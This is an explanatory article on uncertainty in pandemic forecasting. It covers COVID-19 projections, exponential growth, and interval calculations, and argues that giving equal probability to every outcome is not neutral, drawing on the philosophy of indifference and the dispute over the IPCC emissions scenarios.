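# Optimism and pessimism in pandemic forecasting: how to weigh many possible outcomes

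## What a pandemic forecast says and why its range is so wide

A pandemic forecast is an estimate of how many people will fall ill, need hospital care or die from an infectious disease that has spread across much of the world, and by when. Health departments use forecasts to order supplies, staff wards and decide on restrictions. The figures come from mathematical models, specialists' judgment or both, and they can differ greatly in the first months of a new disease. Readers tend to call the low figures optimistic and the high ones pessimistic, and to wonder which to believe.

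COVID-19 is the best-documented case. In a March 2020 essay, John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died (quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *10000 deaths*). He did not commit himself to that figure. According to *The Ioannidis Affair*, a Scientific American opinion piece that the magazine later corrected on several points, his essay also allowed for a toll close to that of the 1918 influenza. On 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Report 9*, an Imperial College London study, that 2.2 million Americans would die if governments imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour on their own, a situation they thought unlikely. The two numbers differ by a factor of 220, mostly because Ioannidis assumed that 1% of the population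 would catch the virus, while the Imperial model had 81% catching it. The assumed death rates among those infected differed only about threefold (0.3% against 0.9%, the Imperial estimate for Britain).

Two weeks later Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House coronavirus task force, projected 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths with strong social distancing and 1 to 2 million without it, according to Axios' *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths* (2020). Specialists also gave wide ranges. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) asked researchers who model infectious diseases how many Americans would die of the disease by the end of 2020, in five surveys between 16 March and 4 May. Across the surveys, the lower end of the panel's range varied from 6,000 to 118,000 deaths, and the upper end from 517,000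 to 1.7 million. The count on 31 December was 336,802.

Nobody could have known that number in March. Forecasters had to describe a future in which 50,000 deaths and a million deaths were both plausible, in a way that others could later check.

### Terms

A *trajectory* is one possible course of an epidemic over time, counted in cases, hospital admissions or deaths. A point prediction gives a single number, while a probabilistic prediction gives a *probability distribution*, which is a range of outcomes with a probability for each. Decision-makers increasingly prefer probabilistic predictions because they convey risk better, according to Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*. In mid-March 2020, for example, a panel of experts surveyed by McAndrew and Reich gave a probability of 66% to more than 100,000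 American deaths by the end of the year and about 45% to more than 250,000. Those figures place the *median*, the value with half the probability on either side of it, between 100,000 and 250,000. The *mean* is the average of all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and a small chance of a very large outcome can pull it far above the median. McAndrew and Reich calculated the panel's probabilities by averaging the experts' answers with equal weight, a method known as a *linear pool*.

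A *prediction interval* is a range that a forecaster says will contain the outcome with a given probability, often 95%. One outcome cannot show whether an interval was sound, since even a sound 95% interval misses one time in twenty. Testing a forecaster's intervals requires many of them, and the share of outcomes that fall inside is their *coverage*. *Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) checked 9.7 million forecasts of American case numbers and found that calibration was worst when it mattered most, with coverage of 95% intervals falling below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Intervals that are too narrow, as these were, show *overconfidence*.

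Intervals can also be too wide, and either fault is hard to detect in a short record. The same expert panel gave thirteen weekly 90% intervals for the number of confirmed cases, and all thirteen contained the outcome. McAndrew and Reich took this as a sign that the intervals were perhaps too wide, but the evidence is thin. If the weeks were independent, a perfectly calibrated panel would capture all thirteen outcomes about one time in four (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

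Strictly, a *forecast* is a prediction of what will happen, with probabilities that account for everything the forecaster is unsure of, including what governments will do. A *scenario projection* is an estimate of what would happen if certain assumptions held, with no probability given to those assumptions. The Imperial figure of 2.2 million and both of Birx's ranges were scenario projections, so judging them afterwards requires checking whether their assumptions held. The final count for 2020 was well above 240,000, but that alone does not prove Birx's lower range wrong, because it assumed strong public health measures and states soon began to loosen theirs. Texas, for example, decided on 18 May to reopen its retail businesses.

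The word "optimism" also causes confusion, because people use it for a low prediction, for a hopeful mood and for a decision to prepare only for the good case. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, kept these separate when he spoke about the projected 100,000 to 240,000 deaths. Axios reported that he told Americans "we should be prepared for it" and, when he asked himself whether the toll would be that high, answered "I hope not". A person can believe a high number, hope for a low one and order hospital beds for a higher one still. Governments do the last when they plan around a *reasonable worst case*, a severe but plausible scenario that they do not expect to happen.

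A forecast is an *optimistic error* if the outcome is worse than predicted and a *pessimistic error* if the outcome is better. Neither term describes the forecaster's mood. McAndrew and Reich recall that a model the federal government used in late March 2020 predicted 81,000 American deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The death forecast was an optimistic error by a factor of four.

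### How small differences grow

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone can still be infected, and each case leads to a roughly constant number of new ones. Cases then grow exponentially, which means they take the same time to double however many there are. If the doubling time is *d* days, one case becomes 2^(*t*/*d*) cases after *t* days. Over six weeks, one case becomes 128 if cases double every 6 days and 16,384 if they double every 3 days. A twofold difference in doubling time therefore produces about an elevenfold difference in cases after three weeks and a 128-fold difference after six. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to exponential growth in epidemics, give this as the reason why small uncertainties in early data make accurate forecasts so hard. They add that people have poor intuition about such growth and tend to underestimate it.

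The resulting ranges are lopsided because growth compounds, so raising the growth rate adds more cases than lowering it by the same amount removes. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that the doubling time is between 3 and 6 days, and her uncertainty about the daily growth rate follows a symmetrical bell curve. The middle of that curve corresponds to a doubling time of 4 days, so her median forecast for week six is about 1,450 cases. The lower end of her range is 128 cases, about 1,300 below the median, while the upper end is almost 15,000 above it.

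Very large outcomes raise the mean but not the median. If the growth rate has an average of *r* and a standard deviation of *s*, cases grow over *t* days by a median factor of e^(*rt*) and a mean factor of e^(*rt* + *s*²*t*²/2). In the example, *s* is about 0.03 per day, so the mean is roughly 20% above the median at three weeks. At six weeks it is about 3,100 cases, more than double the median, and the chance that the outcome will fall below it is nearly three in four. A forecaster who reports the mean will therefore overestimate cases more often than not, even if her assumptions are not pessimistic. One who reports only the median will leave out the large outcomes that hospitals most need to prepare for.

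This kind of uncertainty can extend to whether the epidemic will grow or shrink. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a simple model to Spanish data while the first wave was still rising. In their model, people enter confinement at a daily rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*, because they have essential jobs or break the rules. In the long run, a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) of the people who can still be infected are outside confinement. The reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, then settles at *R*₀ × *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *R*₀ is its initial value. The epidemic shrinks if this product is below 1, but if it is above 1, exponential growth resumes at a slower pace until the epidemic runs out of people to infect. For some time the curve of cases bends downwards in both situations, so an observer can learn very little from the bend alone.

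With data up to 29 March 2020, the model matched past observations well, but its fitted versions gave different forecasts. In 26% of them the lockdown brought the epidemic under control, and in the other 74% it only slowed the spread. Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April. That does not make the 74% a mistake, because the calculation assumed that existing measures would not change, and the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, one day after the data ended.

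Better data would have helped less than one might expect. Castro and colleagues also used the model to generate complete, error-free data for an artificial epidemic that escapes control. When they fitted the model to only the growth phase, the trajectories compatible with the data still diverged, and 3% of them ended with the epidemic under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range either. Three weeks after the real peak in Spain, the predicted dates for confirmed cases first dropping below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

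### One calculation, step by step

Forecasters usually turn such uncertainty into an interval by running a model many times with different inputs. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version for local health departments, using COVID-19 in Michigan as the example. It starts with the hardest case, in which the disease is on its way and there are no local data.

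They begin with the doubling formula and attach to it the chain that leads from infections to deaths. Only some infections become reported cases, after a delay. Some of the reported cases go to hospital after a further delay, and some die later still. For each link in the chain the team set a best guess and a range, taken from earlier studies or expert opinion:

- a doubling time of 3.5 days (range 3 to 4)
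- 25% of infections reported as cases (5% to 50%), after 6 days (4 to 10)
- 10% of reported cases admitted to hospital (2% to 20%), after another 6 days (4 to 10)
- 3% of reported cases fatal (1% to 5%), after 15 days (10 to 20).

Next they drew 10,000 combinations of values from across these ranges. The sampling scheme, called Sobol' sampling, spreads the draws evenly, so that a doubling time of 3.1 days counts for as much as one of 3.5. That is itself an assumption about probabilities, although it looks like the absence of one. Each combination went through the formula and produced a trajectory. For every day the team then lined up the 10,000 results and read off the values that enclose the middle 50% and the middle 95% of them. Six weeks after the first infection, Brouwer and colleagues obtained these daily figures:

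| Per day, after six weeks | Best guess | Middle 50% | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 4,100 | 2,400–7,800 | 1,500–15,100 |
| Actual infections | 54,000 | 33,000–154,000 | 12,000–653,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 120 | 60–190 | 20–550 |
| Deaths | 6 | 3–11 | 1–33 |

In the row for reported cases, only the doubling time is uncertain. Six weeks contain twelve doublings of 3.5 days, which gives the best guess of 2^12, or 4,096 cases. If cases double every 4 days, the formula gives 1,448, and if they double every 3 days, it gives 16,384. An uncertainty of half a day either way in the doubling time therefore produces the whole tenfold interval. The range is lopsided here too, since the average over all doubling times between 3 and 4 days is about 5,500 cases, a third above the median.

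The top of the 95% interval for actual infections is more than fifty times the bottom, because the estimate depends on two more unknowns, the reporting delay and the share of infections that are reported. That share alone spans a factor of ten. The interval is still much narrower than the range between the best and worst conceivable cases. The formula gives about 5,800 infections a day if every input takes its mildest value, and 3.3 million if every input takes its most alarming one. Few of the draws come near either extreme, because that requires extreme values for all the inputs at once. A planner who combines worst-case assumptions ends up far outside the 95% interval, usually without noticing.

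Local data and a shorter horizon narrow the range considerably. For Michigan on 1 November 2020, the same team fitted the formula to four weeks of records, let the fitted values vary by 25% either way, and looked only two weeks ahead. They projected 6,600 reported cases a day, with a 95% interval of 4,100 to 12,000, a threefold range. They regard projections beyond two weeks as generally unreliable in this phase, and give the six-week figures to convey the scale of what may be coming.

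Brouwer and colleagues also insist that none of these are forecasts. The intervals assume that nothing changes, so the 95% is the share of the model's runs that fall inside them, not the probability that the real count will.

### What such a calculation leaves out

Modellers commonly classify uncertainty by its source. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* distinguishes four main sources: the model's parameter values, chance, the starting conditions, and the model's structure. Drawing 10,000 combinations of inputs addresses uncertainty in the parameters but captures little or none of the uncertainty from the other three sources.

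Forecasts in early 2020 started from badly wrong estimates of how many people were infected. Between March and April, experts surveyed by McAndrew and Reich gave median answers between 6% and 16% for the share of American infections that had been confirmed as cases. Models that looked back a year later suggested that the share might have been as low as 0.1%, and that there were 100 to 1,000 times as many infections in early March as estimated at the time. If cases double every 3 days, a hundredfold undercount means that the epidemic is about 20 days further along than estimated. The later estimates are also very uncertain, but most of them indicate that early infections were undercounted.

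Errors in the form of the model are harder to detect, because quite different models can fit the same record. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found several sets of assumptions that all reproduced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but gave very different numbers of people who had caught the virus and become immune, which determines how much further an epidemic can run. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* warns that a short series of early counts can fit both exponential growth and a slower kind, in which the doubling time lengthens as the epidemic goes on. Forecasters can expose such errors by comparing a model with other models or with later observations, but not by running the same model more times.

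Even a real exponential phase has to end, because the virus runs out of people to infect. At the upper end of the Michigan calculation, 653,000 infections a day, about three million of the state's roughly ten million people would already have caught the virus. The formula does not account for the shrinking number of people left to infect. The limited number of people also makes the final toll of an uncontrolled epidemic depend much less on its speed than the week-six count does. In the British projections of Ferguson and colleagues, increasing *R*₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 raises deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic from 410,000 to 550,000, or by about a third.

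Chance matters most while cases are few. Some people infect far more others than the average, and King and colleagues explain that because of this superspreading, many introductions of a disease die out, while those that take hold may grow faster at first, which can inflate early estimates of *R*₀. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, a theoretical study, shows that chance can make an outbreak's final size hard to predict even when a forecaster knows every rate exactly. In its simplest model of an outbreak that is already dying out, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the mean unless people stop being infectious at more than about 2.4 times the rate at which they infect others.

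The largest omission from pandemic forecasts is how people and governments will respond. Ferguson and colleagues held *R*₀ at 2.4 for Britain and varied only the policy. Their projected deaths over two years ranged from 8,700 under the strictest package of measures to 510,000 with no measures. Uncertainty about the biology changed their totals much less. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues compared, only three included changes in social distancing or other behaviour during the forecast period.

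In the summer of 2020, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues projected COVID-19 cases for 72 cities and regions, two to three months ahead, to help choose sites for a vaccine trial. They ran five scenarios for each place, from unchanged restrictions to a moderate shift, and used the lowest and highest of the scenarios' middle results as bounds. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* (2023) reports that the real count fell within the bounds in 27 places and outside them in 45, and that most of the misses were too optimistic. Of 17 possible explanations, only whether the team had guessed future policy correctly was statistically significant when they considered the factors together. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but the raw counts show a clear difference, with 25 of 51 projections succeeding where the policy assumption was right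 and 2 of 21 where it was wrong. The method also contributed to the misses, because bounds based on the middle results of five policy scenarios leave out most of the uncertainty from other sources.

Predictions that ignore behaviour can be too low or too high. In the 2020 projections, ignoring it was mostly associated with numbers that were too low. For the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015, overestimation was the danger. According to the review *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, models that assume exponential growth can greatly overestimate an epidemic when they don't account for interventions and people's own precautions. Michigan's cases in the spring of 2021 also came in below projections. Based on the situation on 5 April, Brouwer and colleagues projected 14,200 reported cases a day after four weeks if nothing changed, and 7,400 if transmission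 fell by a quarter. The cases the state eventually recorded matched a 45% fall in transmission.

A new variant can throw a projection off just as much. King and colleagues compare two strains, one whose cases each infect 1.1 other people on average and one whose cases infect 1.2, both with an infectious period of one day. The faster strain takes about 46 days to go from 1% of infections to half. Until near the end of that time, a model fitted to total case numbers would reflect little more than the old strain's growth.

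## Why giving every outcome the same probability is not neutral

Early in an epidemic, models can show which trajectories are possible without showing how likely each one is. Anyone who has to act on the range must still weigh the trajectories somehow. Giving them all the same probability, or *equal odds* for short, adds something to the evidence, even though it may seem fair and neutral, because the answer depends on how the forecaster happens to describe the possibilities.

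### The principle of indifference

The idea comes from games of chance. Three of a die's six faces are even, so the probability of rolling an even number is three out of six. In an 1814 essay, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace extended this method beyond gambling. He defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are "equally undecided about" the cases (quoted by the philosopher of science John Norton in *Problems for Probability*). The economist John Maynard Keynes named the rule the *principle of indifference* in 1921. He wrote that alternatives must get equal probabilities "if there is an absence of positive ground for assigning unequal ones", and immediately warned that the rule could lead to contradictions.

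The case for the principle is strong. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes, A, B and C, will happen, and that a forecaster knows nothing else about them. If she gives A a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, she needs a reason for favouring A, and she has none. The physicist E. T. Jaynes turned this into a short proof. If she knows nothing that distinguishes the outcomes, swapping the labels A and B should not change her probabilities, so A and B must have the same probability. The same goes for every other pair. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each must be a third.

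The principle still has defenders. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, uses a thought experiment in which a person's confidence in any one outcome should intuitively fall as the number of possible outcomes grows. Equal probabilities fit this intuition, since each of *n* outcomes gets a probability of 1/*n*.

*Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, a philosophy article, distinguishes two claims that are both called the principle of indifference. Keynes held only that outcomes deserve equal probability when the evidence bears on them symmetrically. Other philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, also hold that outcomes always count as symmetrical when there is no evidence about them. Jaynes's proof needs the symmetry as a premise. A forecaster who gives every doubling time the same probability because she knows nothing about doubling times is relying on the second,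 stronger claim.

### One range, three answers

The doubling example shows how much that claim can cost. One case grows for six weeks with a doubling time between 3 and 6 days, and ends as anything from 128 to 16,384 cases. Suppose the forecaster knows this and nothing more. She can apply equal odds in at least three ways:

- **To the doubling time.** Half the probability then lies on each side of 4.5 days. Six weeks contain 42/4.5 = 9.33 doublings, so her median is 2^9.33, or 645 cases.
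- **To the daily growth rate.** The rate is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so it runs from 0.116 to 0.231 per day. The midpoint, 0.173, corresponds to a doubling time of 4 days. That makes 10.5 doublings, and a median of 2^10.5, or 1,448 cases.
- **To the final count.** The midpoint between 128 and 16,384 is 8,256 cases.

The probability of a large epidemic changes just as much. Cases exceed 1,448 if they double faster than every 4 days. Those doubling times span one day of her three-day range, so the probability is 1/3 if every doubling time is equally likely. It is 1/2 if every growth rate is equally likely, because the growth rates that produce more than 1,448 cases make up the upper half of the range. If every final count is equally likely, it is 92%, because 14,936 of the 16,256 cases between the two ends lie above 1,448. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for 8,192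 cases, or thirteen doublings.

| Equal odds over | Median | Chance of more than 1,448 cases | Chance of more than 8,192 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 645 | 33% | 8% |
| Daily growth rate | 1,448 | 50% | 14% |
| Final count | 8,256 | 92% | 50% |

A hospital that runs out of beds at 8,192 cases therefore has either a small chance or an even chance of running out, depending on the row, even though the evidence is the same in all three. An epidemiologist may argue that the growth rate is the natural quantity to use because estimates of it tend to have roughly symmetrical errors. That may well be a good reason, but it relies on knowledge about epidemics and how people measure them, rather than on indifference.

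The forecaster also chooses the limits of the range. If they decide that doubling times of up to 12 days are possible, the median falls from 645 cases to about 49 under equal odds over doubling time, but only from 8,256 to 8,198 under equal odds over the final count.

The more evidence forecasters have, the less it matters which quantity they draw evenly. Brouwer and colleagues drew their Michigan doubling times evenly from a narrower range, 3 to 4 days, which gives a median of 4,096 cases for week six. Even draws over the growth rate would have given 4,871, and even draws over the case count 8,916. If data had narrowed the doubling time to between 3.4 and 3.6 days, the three medians would have been 4,096, 4,124 and 4,241, too close for the choice to matter much. Giving every outcome the same probability therefore does the most harm in the first weeks of an epidemic, when forecasters have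 the least other evidence.

### Splitting a scenario

The same thing happens when scenarios have names instead of numbers. Suppose a planner lists a good, a middling and a bad course of the epidemic and gives each the same probability, so the bad one gets a third. A colleague then points out that hospitals might or might not cope in the bad course, and the planner splits it in two. The list now has four entries at 25% each, and the probability of a bad course has risen to a half. Splitting the good course instead would have lowered it to a quarter, and listing five bad courses with one good and one middling would have raised it to 71%, even though the virus is the same in every case. A planner who worries about hospitals will naturally distinguish more kinds of bad outcome, and giving each entry the same probability then makes her forecast more pessimistic.

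Keynes knew of this problem, and Norton (2008) retells one of his examples in *Ignorance and Indifference*. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody knows which. If the three are treated as equally likely, France gets a probability of one third. But if the options are described as France and the British Isles, France gets a half. Keynes also considered a book whose colour nobody has seen. If red and not red are equally likely, red gets a half. By the same argument, black and blue also get a half each, so the probabilities add up to more than one.

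An obvious fix is to split the outcomes until they can't be split any further, and only then give them equal probabilities. This works for two coin tosses, where each of the four possible sequences has a probability of one quarter. Getting no heads, one head or two heads are not equally likely, because one head can happen in two ways. Norton objects that in many problems the outcomes can always be split further. Any range of doubling times, for example, can be divided into smaller ranges indefinitely.

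Counting cases in whole numbers does not make equal probabilities neutral either. Giving every count from 128 to 16,384 the same probability produces the highest of the three medians. But this is not the finest possible list of outcomes, since the same number of cases can fall on different people. In a state of ten million, there are about 600 times as many possible groups of 16,384 people as of 16,383. If every possible group of infected people gets the same probability, the count is almost certain (99.8%) to be exactly 16,384, the worst value on the list. This forecast is absurd because it treats infections as independent of one another and of how the disease spreads.

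### The search for a correct description

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the best-known version of the problem in the nineteenth century. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. Someone then draws a *chord*, a straight line from one point of the circle to another, at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

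If one end of the chord is at a corner of the triangle and every direction is equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because the chord is longer than the triangle's sides only when it passes through the triangle, which it does for 60 of the 180 possible degrees. If every distance from the centre is equally likely, the answer is 1/2, because the triangle's sides are halfway between the centre and the edge. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the chord is longer only when its midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers was right or wrong, because the question was "badly posed".

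Jaynes thought the question did have an answer. It doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if we enlarge or move the circle. Only the second method, which gives 1/2, meets this condition. The general strategy is to ask which changes of description should make no difference, then look for probabilities that stay the same under those changes. This property is called *invariance*.

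Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, used the same strategy for quantities such as durations. If a forecaster knows nothing about a doubling time, her probabilities should not depend on whether she measures it in days or hours. The only probabilities that meet this condition are proportional to 1/*d*, where *d* is the doubling time. Ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are then equally likely, so a doubling time of 3 to 4.24 days is as likely as one of 4.24 to 6. The median after six weeks is then 955 cases. Jeffreys's rule gives the same answer if she applies it to the growth rate, which is a constant divided by the doubling time, so it removes the disagreement between the first two rows of the table. However, she could equally apply the rule to the final count, which she might measure in single cases or in thousands, and the median would then be 1,448.

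Norton has two further objections. First, a person who measures in minutes and one who measures in seconds both know that one number will be sixty times the other. Their situations are therefore not exactly alike, and Jaynes has to rely on it being plausible that the difference is harmless. The second, more serious objection concerns a number between 0 and 1 about which nothing else is known. There are many ways to redescribe this number that are perfectly symmetric with the original description, and Norton proves that no probability distribution can stay the same under all of them. The less we know, the more ways we can redescribe the problem and the more conditions a distribution has to meet, until no distribution can meet them all.

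A glass holds wine and water in unknown proportions, with at most twice as much of one as of the other. If every ratio of water to wine is equally likely, the probability that there is more wine than water is 1/3, but if every ratio of wine to water is equally likely, it is 2/3. Neither ratio is a more natural choice. In 1973 Jaynes suggested that such puzzles leave so much unspecified that "no solution can conform" to all the invariances. Norton notes that Jaynes's final book omits this admission, although Jaynes had found no solution.

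*Maximum entropy*, a method that Jaynes championed, extends equal odds to problems with some evidence. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a list of outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is −Σ *p* ln *p*. The forecaster picks the highest-entropy distribution that fits what she knows. If she lists doubling times of 3, 4, 5 and 6 days and knows nothing more, each gets 25%. If she also knows that the average must be 5 days, they get 12%, 18%, 28% and 42%. This is a sensible way to use partial evidence, but she still has to supply the list. For a continuous range, the highest-entropy distribution is flat in whichever quantity she chose to measure, so the method reproduces the three rows of the table. She can avoid this by specifying a baseline distribution and staying as close to it as the evidence allows, but then the baseline supplies the starting probabilities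 that equal odds was supposed to provide.

### Whether to give up equal odds or give up probabilities

The philosopher Roger White defends indifference in the modest form that Keynes held, and blames the contradictions on careless judgments of symmetry. His argument also applies to the doubling example. Suppose the evidence supports a doubling time of 3 to 4 days and one of 4 to 5 days equally, because the two ranges are equally wide in days. Suppose it also supports 3 to 4 days and 4 to 6 days equally, because those ranges are equally wide in growth rates. Then it supports 4 to 5 days exactly as strongly as 4 to 6 days, which cannot be right if there is any chance of a doubling time between 5 and 6 days. This contradiction arises before anyone assigns a probability, so at least one of the judgments of symmetry must be false, and the contradiction does not count against the principle of indifference.

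This defends the principle but does not help the forecaster much, because she still does not know which judgment is false. It also assumes that the evidence must favour one range or support both equally. Norton describes a view on which she may decline to compare them. She can say that "4 to 6 days" has more support than the narrower range within it, "4 to 5 days", without comparing "3 to 4 days" with either.

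Norton accepts the conclusion that White treats as absurd. He argues that if someone is completely ignorant, every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible has the same degree of support, and so does every part of it. For example, "4 to 5 days" has the same support as "4 to 6 days". These degrees of support do not add up as probabilities must, so a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. Norton regards the principle of indifference as close to a platitude, and thinks problems arise only when people turn it into numbers that sum to one.

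On Norton's account, a completely ignorant forecaster cannot attach a probability to any outcome, so she has no median, mean or expected number of hospital beds. Norton asks whether giving up probabilities is too severe a response. It probably is for someone who has to order ventilators, at least if the analysis stops there.

One compromise is to use *imprecise probabilities*, which are ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a forecaster might say that the chance of more than 1,448 cases is between 33% and 92%, the lowest and highest values in the table. According to Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, some philosophers have tried to save the principle from its paradoxes this way. The range shows how much the probability depends on the way the outcomes are described, but it can be useless if it is too wide. Suppose the epidemic is either fast or slow, and new data arrive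 that are ten times as probable if it is fast. A forecaster who had put the chance of a fast epidemic between 5% and 95% should now put it between 34% and 99%. One who had put it between 0% and 100% must leave it there, however much data she collects, because evidence cannot change a probability of 0% or 100%.

Averaging the three answers in the table, which gives 58%, would not solve her problem. It gives each description the same probability, and her list of descriptions is as arbitrary as any list of outcomes.

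### The dispute over the IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best-documented case of scientists treating scenarios as equally likely comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. The panel called them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". It also said that it did not judge which were preferable, and that the set left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. The panel then used 35 of these scenarios and a range of climate models to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 without policies to limit climate change.

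In May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that the world must first assess how likely warming is in order to combat it. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

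That same month the climate scientists Wigley and Raper supplied the missing probabilities in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They quoted the panel's statement that no scenario was the most likely one, then wrote, "We therefore assume all 35 emissions scenarios to be equally likely." They combined the scenarios with 25 values for the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases and five values for each of three other factors, for a total of 109,375 model runs. The runs gave a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C, with a 1.7% probability of warming below 1.4°C and a 0.6% probability of warming above 5.8°C.

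The panel had declined to say how likely the scenarios were, and Wigley and Raper read this as a statement that they were equally likely. Their percentages depend on that reading, and therefore on how the panel had divided the future into scenarios. The scenarios form four families, but the panel split one of them, A1, into three groups according to energy technology, which makes six groups. If the four families are equally likely, A1 has a probability of 25%, but if the six groups are equally likely, it has 50%. The fossil-fuel-intensive version of A1 gets 8% if each family's share is divided equally among its groups, and 17% if all six groups count equally. Wigley and Raper gave each individual scenario the same weight, so each family's weight depended on how many scenarios the modelling teams had written for it.

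They wrote that the assumption "warrants further investigation" and gave reasons to doubt it. For instance, some high-emissions scenarios implied so much ozone pollution that governments would probably act against it for reasons other than climate, which would also reduce the warming. Giving every scenario the same probability left out this evidence that some were less likely than others.

The choice of distribution made little difference for the climate's sensitivity. Wigley and Raper got a median warming of 3.2°C with a flat distribution and 3.0°C with a lopsided, peaked one. They also explained that the middle of the panel's range should be more likely than its ends because, as in the Michigan calculation, an extreme result needs several extreme inputs at once. A modeller therefore cannot give equal probability to every value of each input and also to every outcome.

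The IPCC (2007) summarised the dispute without settling it. Schneider's side argued that if experts do not assign probabilities, decision-makers will do so themselves, without the experts' techniques for controlling bias. The other side argued that when even the structure of the models is in dispute, such probabilities may misrepresent how uncertain the future is. Wigley and Raper's paper supports both arguments to some extent. It supplied the missing probabilities within a year, as Schneider's side would expect, but its precise-looking interval rested on a guess. The question remains open, so guides such as EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) are still useful.

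### "I do not know which" and "each is as likely"

Someone who says "I do not know whether the epidemic will be good, middling or bad" is describing their own knowledge, and this does not commit them to thinking the three outcomes equally likely. Giving each outcome the same probability is a claim about the epidemic. It implies, for example, that a course that is either middling or bad is twice as likely as a good one, and that in a long series of such forecasts the bad course should occur about a third of the time. It is easy to move from the first statement to the second, as Wigley and Raper did in a single sentence.

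Norton uses two coins to show that a person can assign the same probability from knowledge or from ignorance. If somebody tosses two fair coins, the chance of exactly one head is a half, and anyone who knows how coins fall can say so with confidence. If two coins lie in a display case, someone who doesn't know how they got there might also say a half. But a collector may well have laid them out to show both sides, in which case exactly one head is certain.

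The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, treats uncertainty as the normal starting point. He calls being entitled to treat something as a risk with a known probability "a cognitive achievement", and argues that indifference principles fail because they make it trivial. In an epidemic, this achievement means estimating growth from data, comparing the disease with earlier ones and checking old forecasts against what happened. If a forecaster skips these steps and reports 33% for each of three scenarios, her readers cannot tell from the numbers that she skipped them.

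### When equal odds makes sense

Equal probabilities are right when something in the world makes the outcomes equally likely. The faces of a die are equally likely to land up because manufacturers make dice as close to perfect cubes as they can and players roll them hard. Health researchers create equal chances on purpose when they draw households by lot from a list for a survey of past infections, or assign trial volunteers by lot to a vaccine or a placebo. No similar process makes a doubling time of 3 days as likely as one of 6, or a severe epidemic as likely as a mild one.

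Equal odds are also useful as a benchmark. If a forecaster's probabilities do no better over many questions than equal odds over the same answers, her knowledge has added nothing. Researchers have tested experts' COVID-19 forecasts this way. The benchmark also depends on how the outcomes are described, so researchers have to fix the list of answers before the outcome is known. Otherwise they could make any forecaster look good by adding answers that nobody considers possible, since equal odds would put probability on them.

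Planners sometimes use a decision rule named after Laplace, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. They can use it to choose an action without believing that the outcomes really are equally likely. Modellers can likewise spread their runs evenly over a range of values just to find out which inputs matter most.

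## How forecasters weigh outcomes, and whether this beats equal odds

In the first days of an outbreak, forecasters usually know something about earlier outbreaks and how the pathogen spreads, so they can treat some outcomes as more probable than others. They typically start from the record of past outbreaks, adjust it for the current pathogen, and express the result as probabilities or percentiles. They then combine forecasts from several people or models, update them as data arrive, and score them once they know the outcome. The scores show whether the forecasts were better than equal odds.

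### The hantavirus cluster on the *Hondius*

On 2 May 2026, British authorities told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a cluster of severe respiratory illness on the *Hondius*, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship. The cause was Andes virus, a South American hantavirus. People normally catch hantaviruses from infected rodents, but Andes virus can also spread from person to person. Someone who knew only that a pandemic would either follow or not might have put the odds at 50/50.

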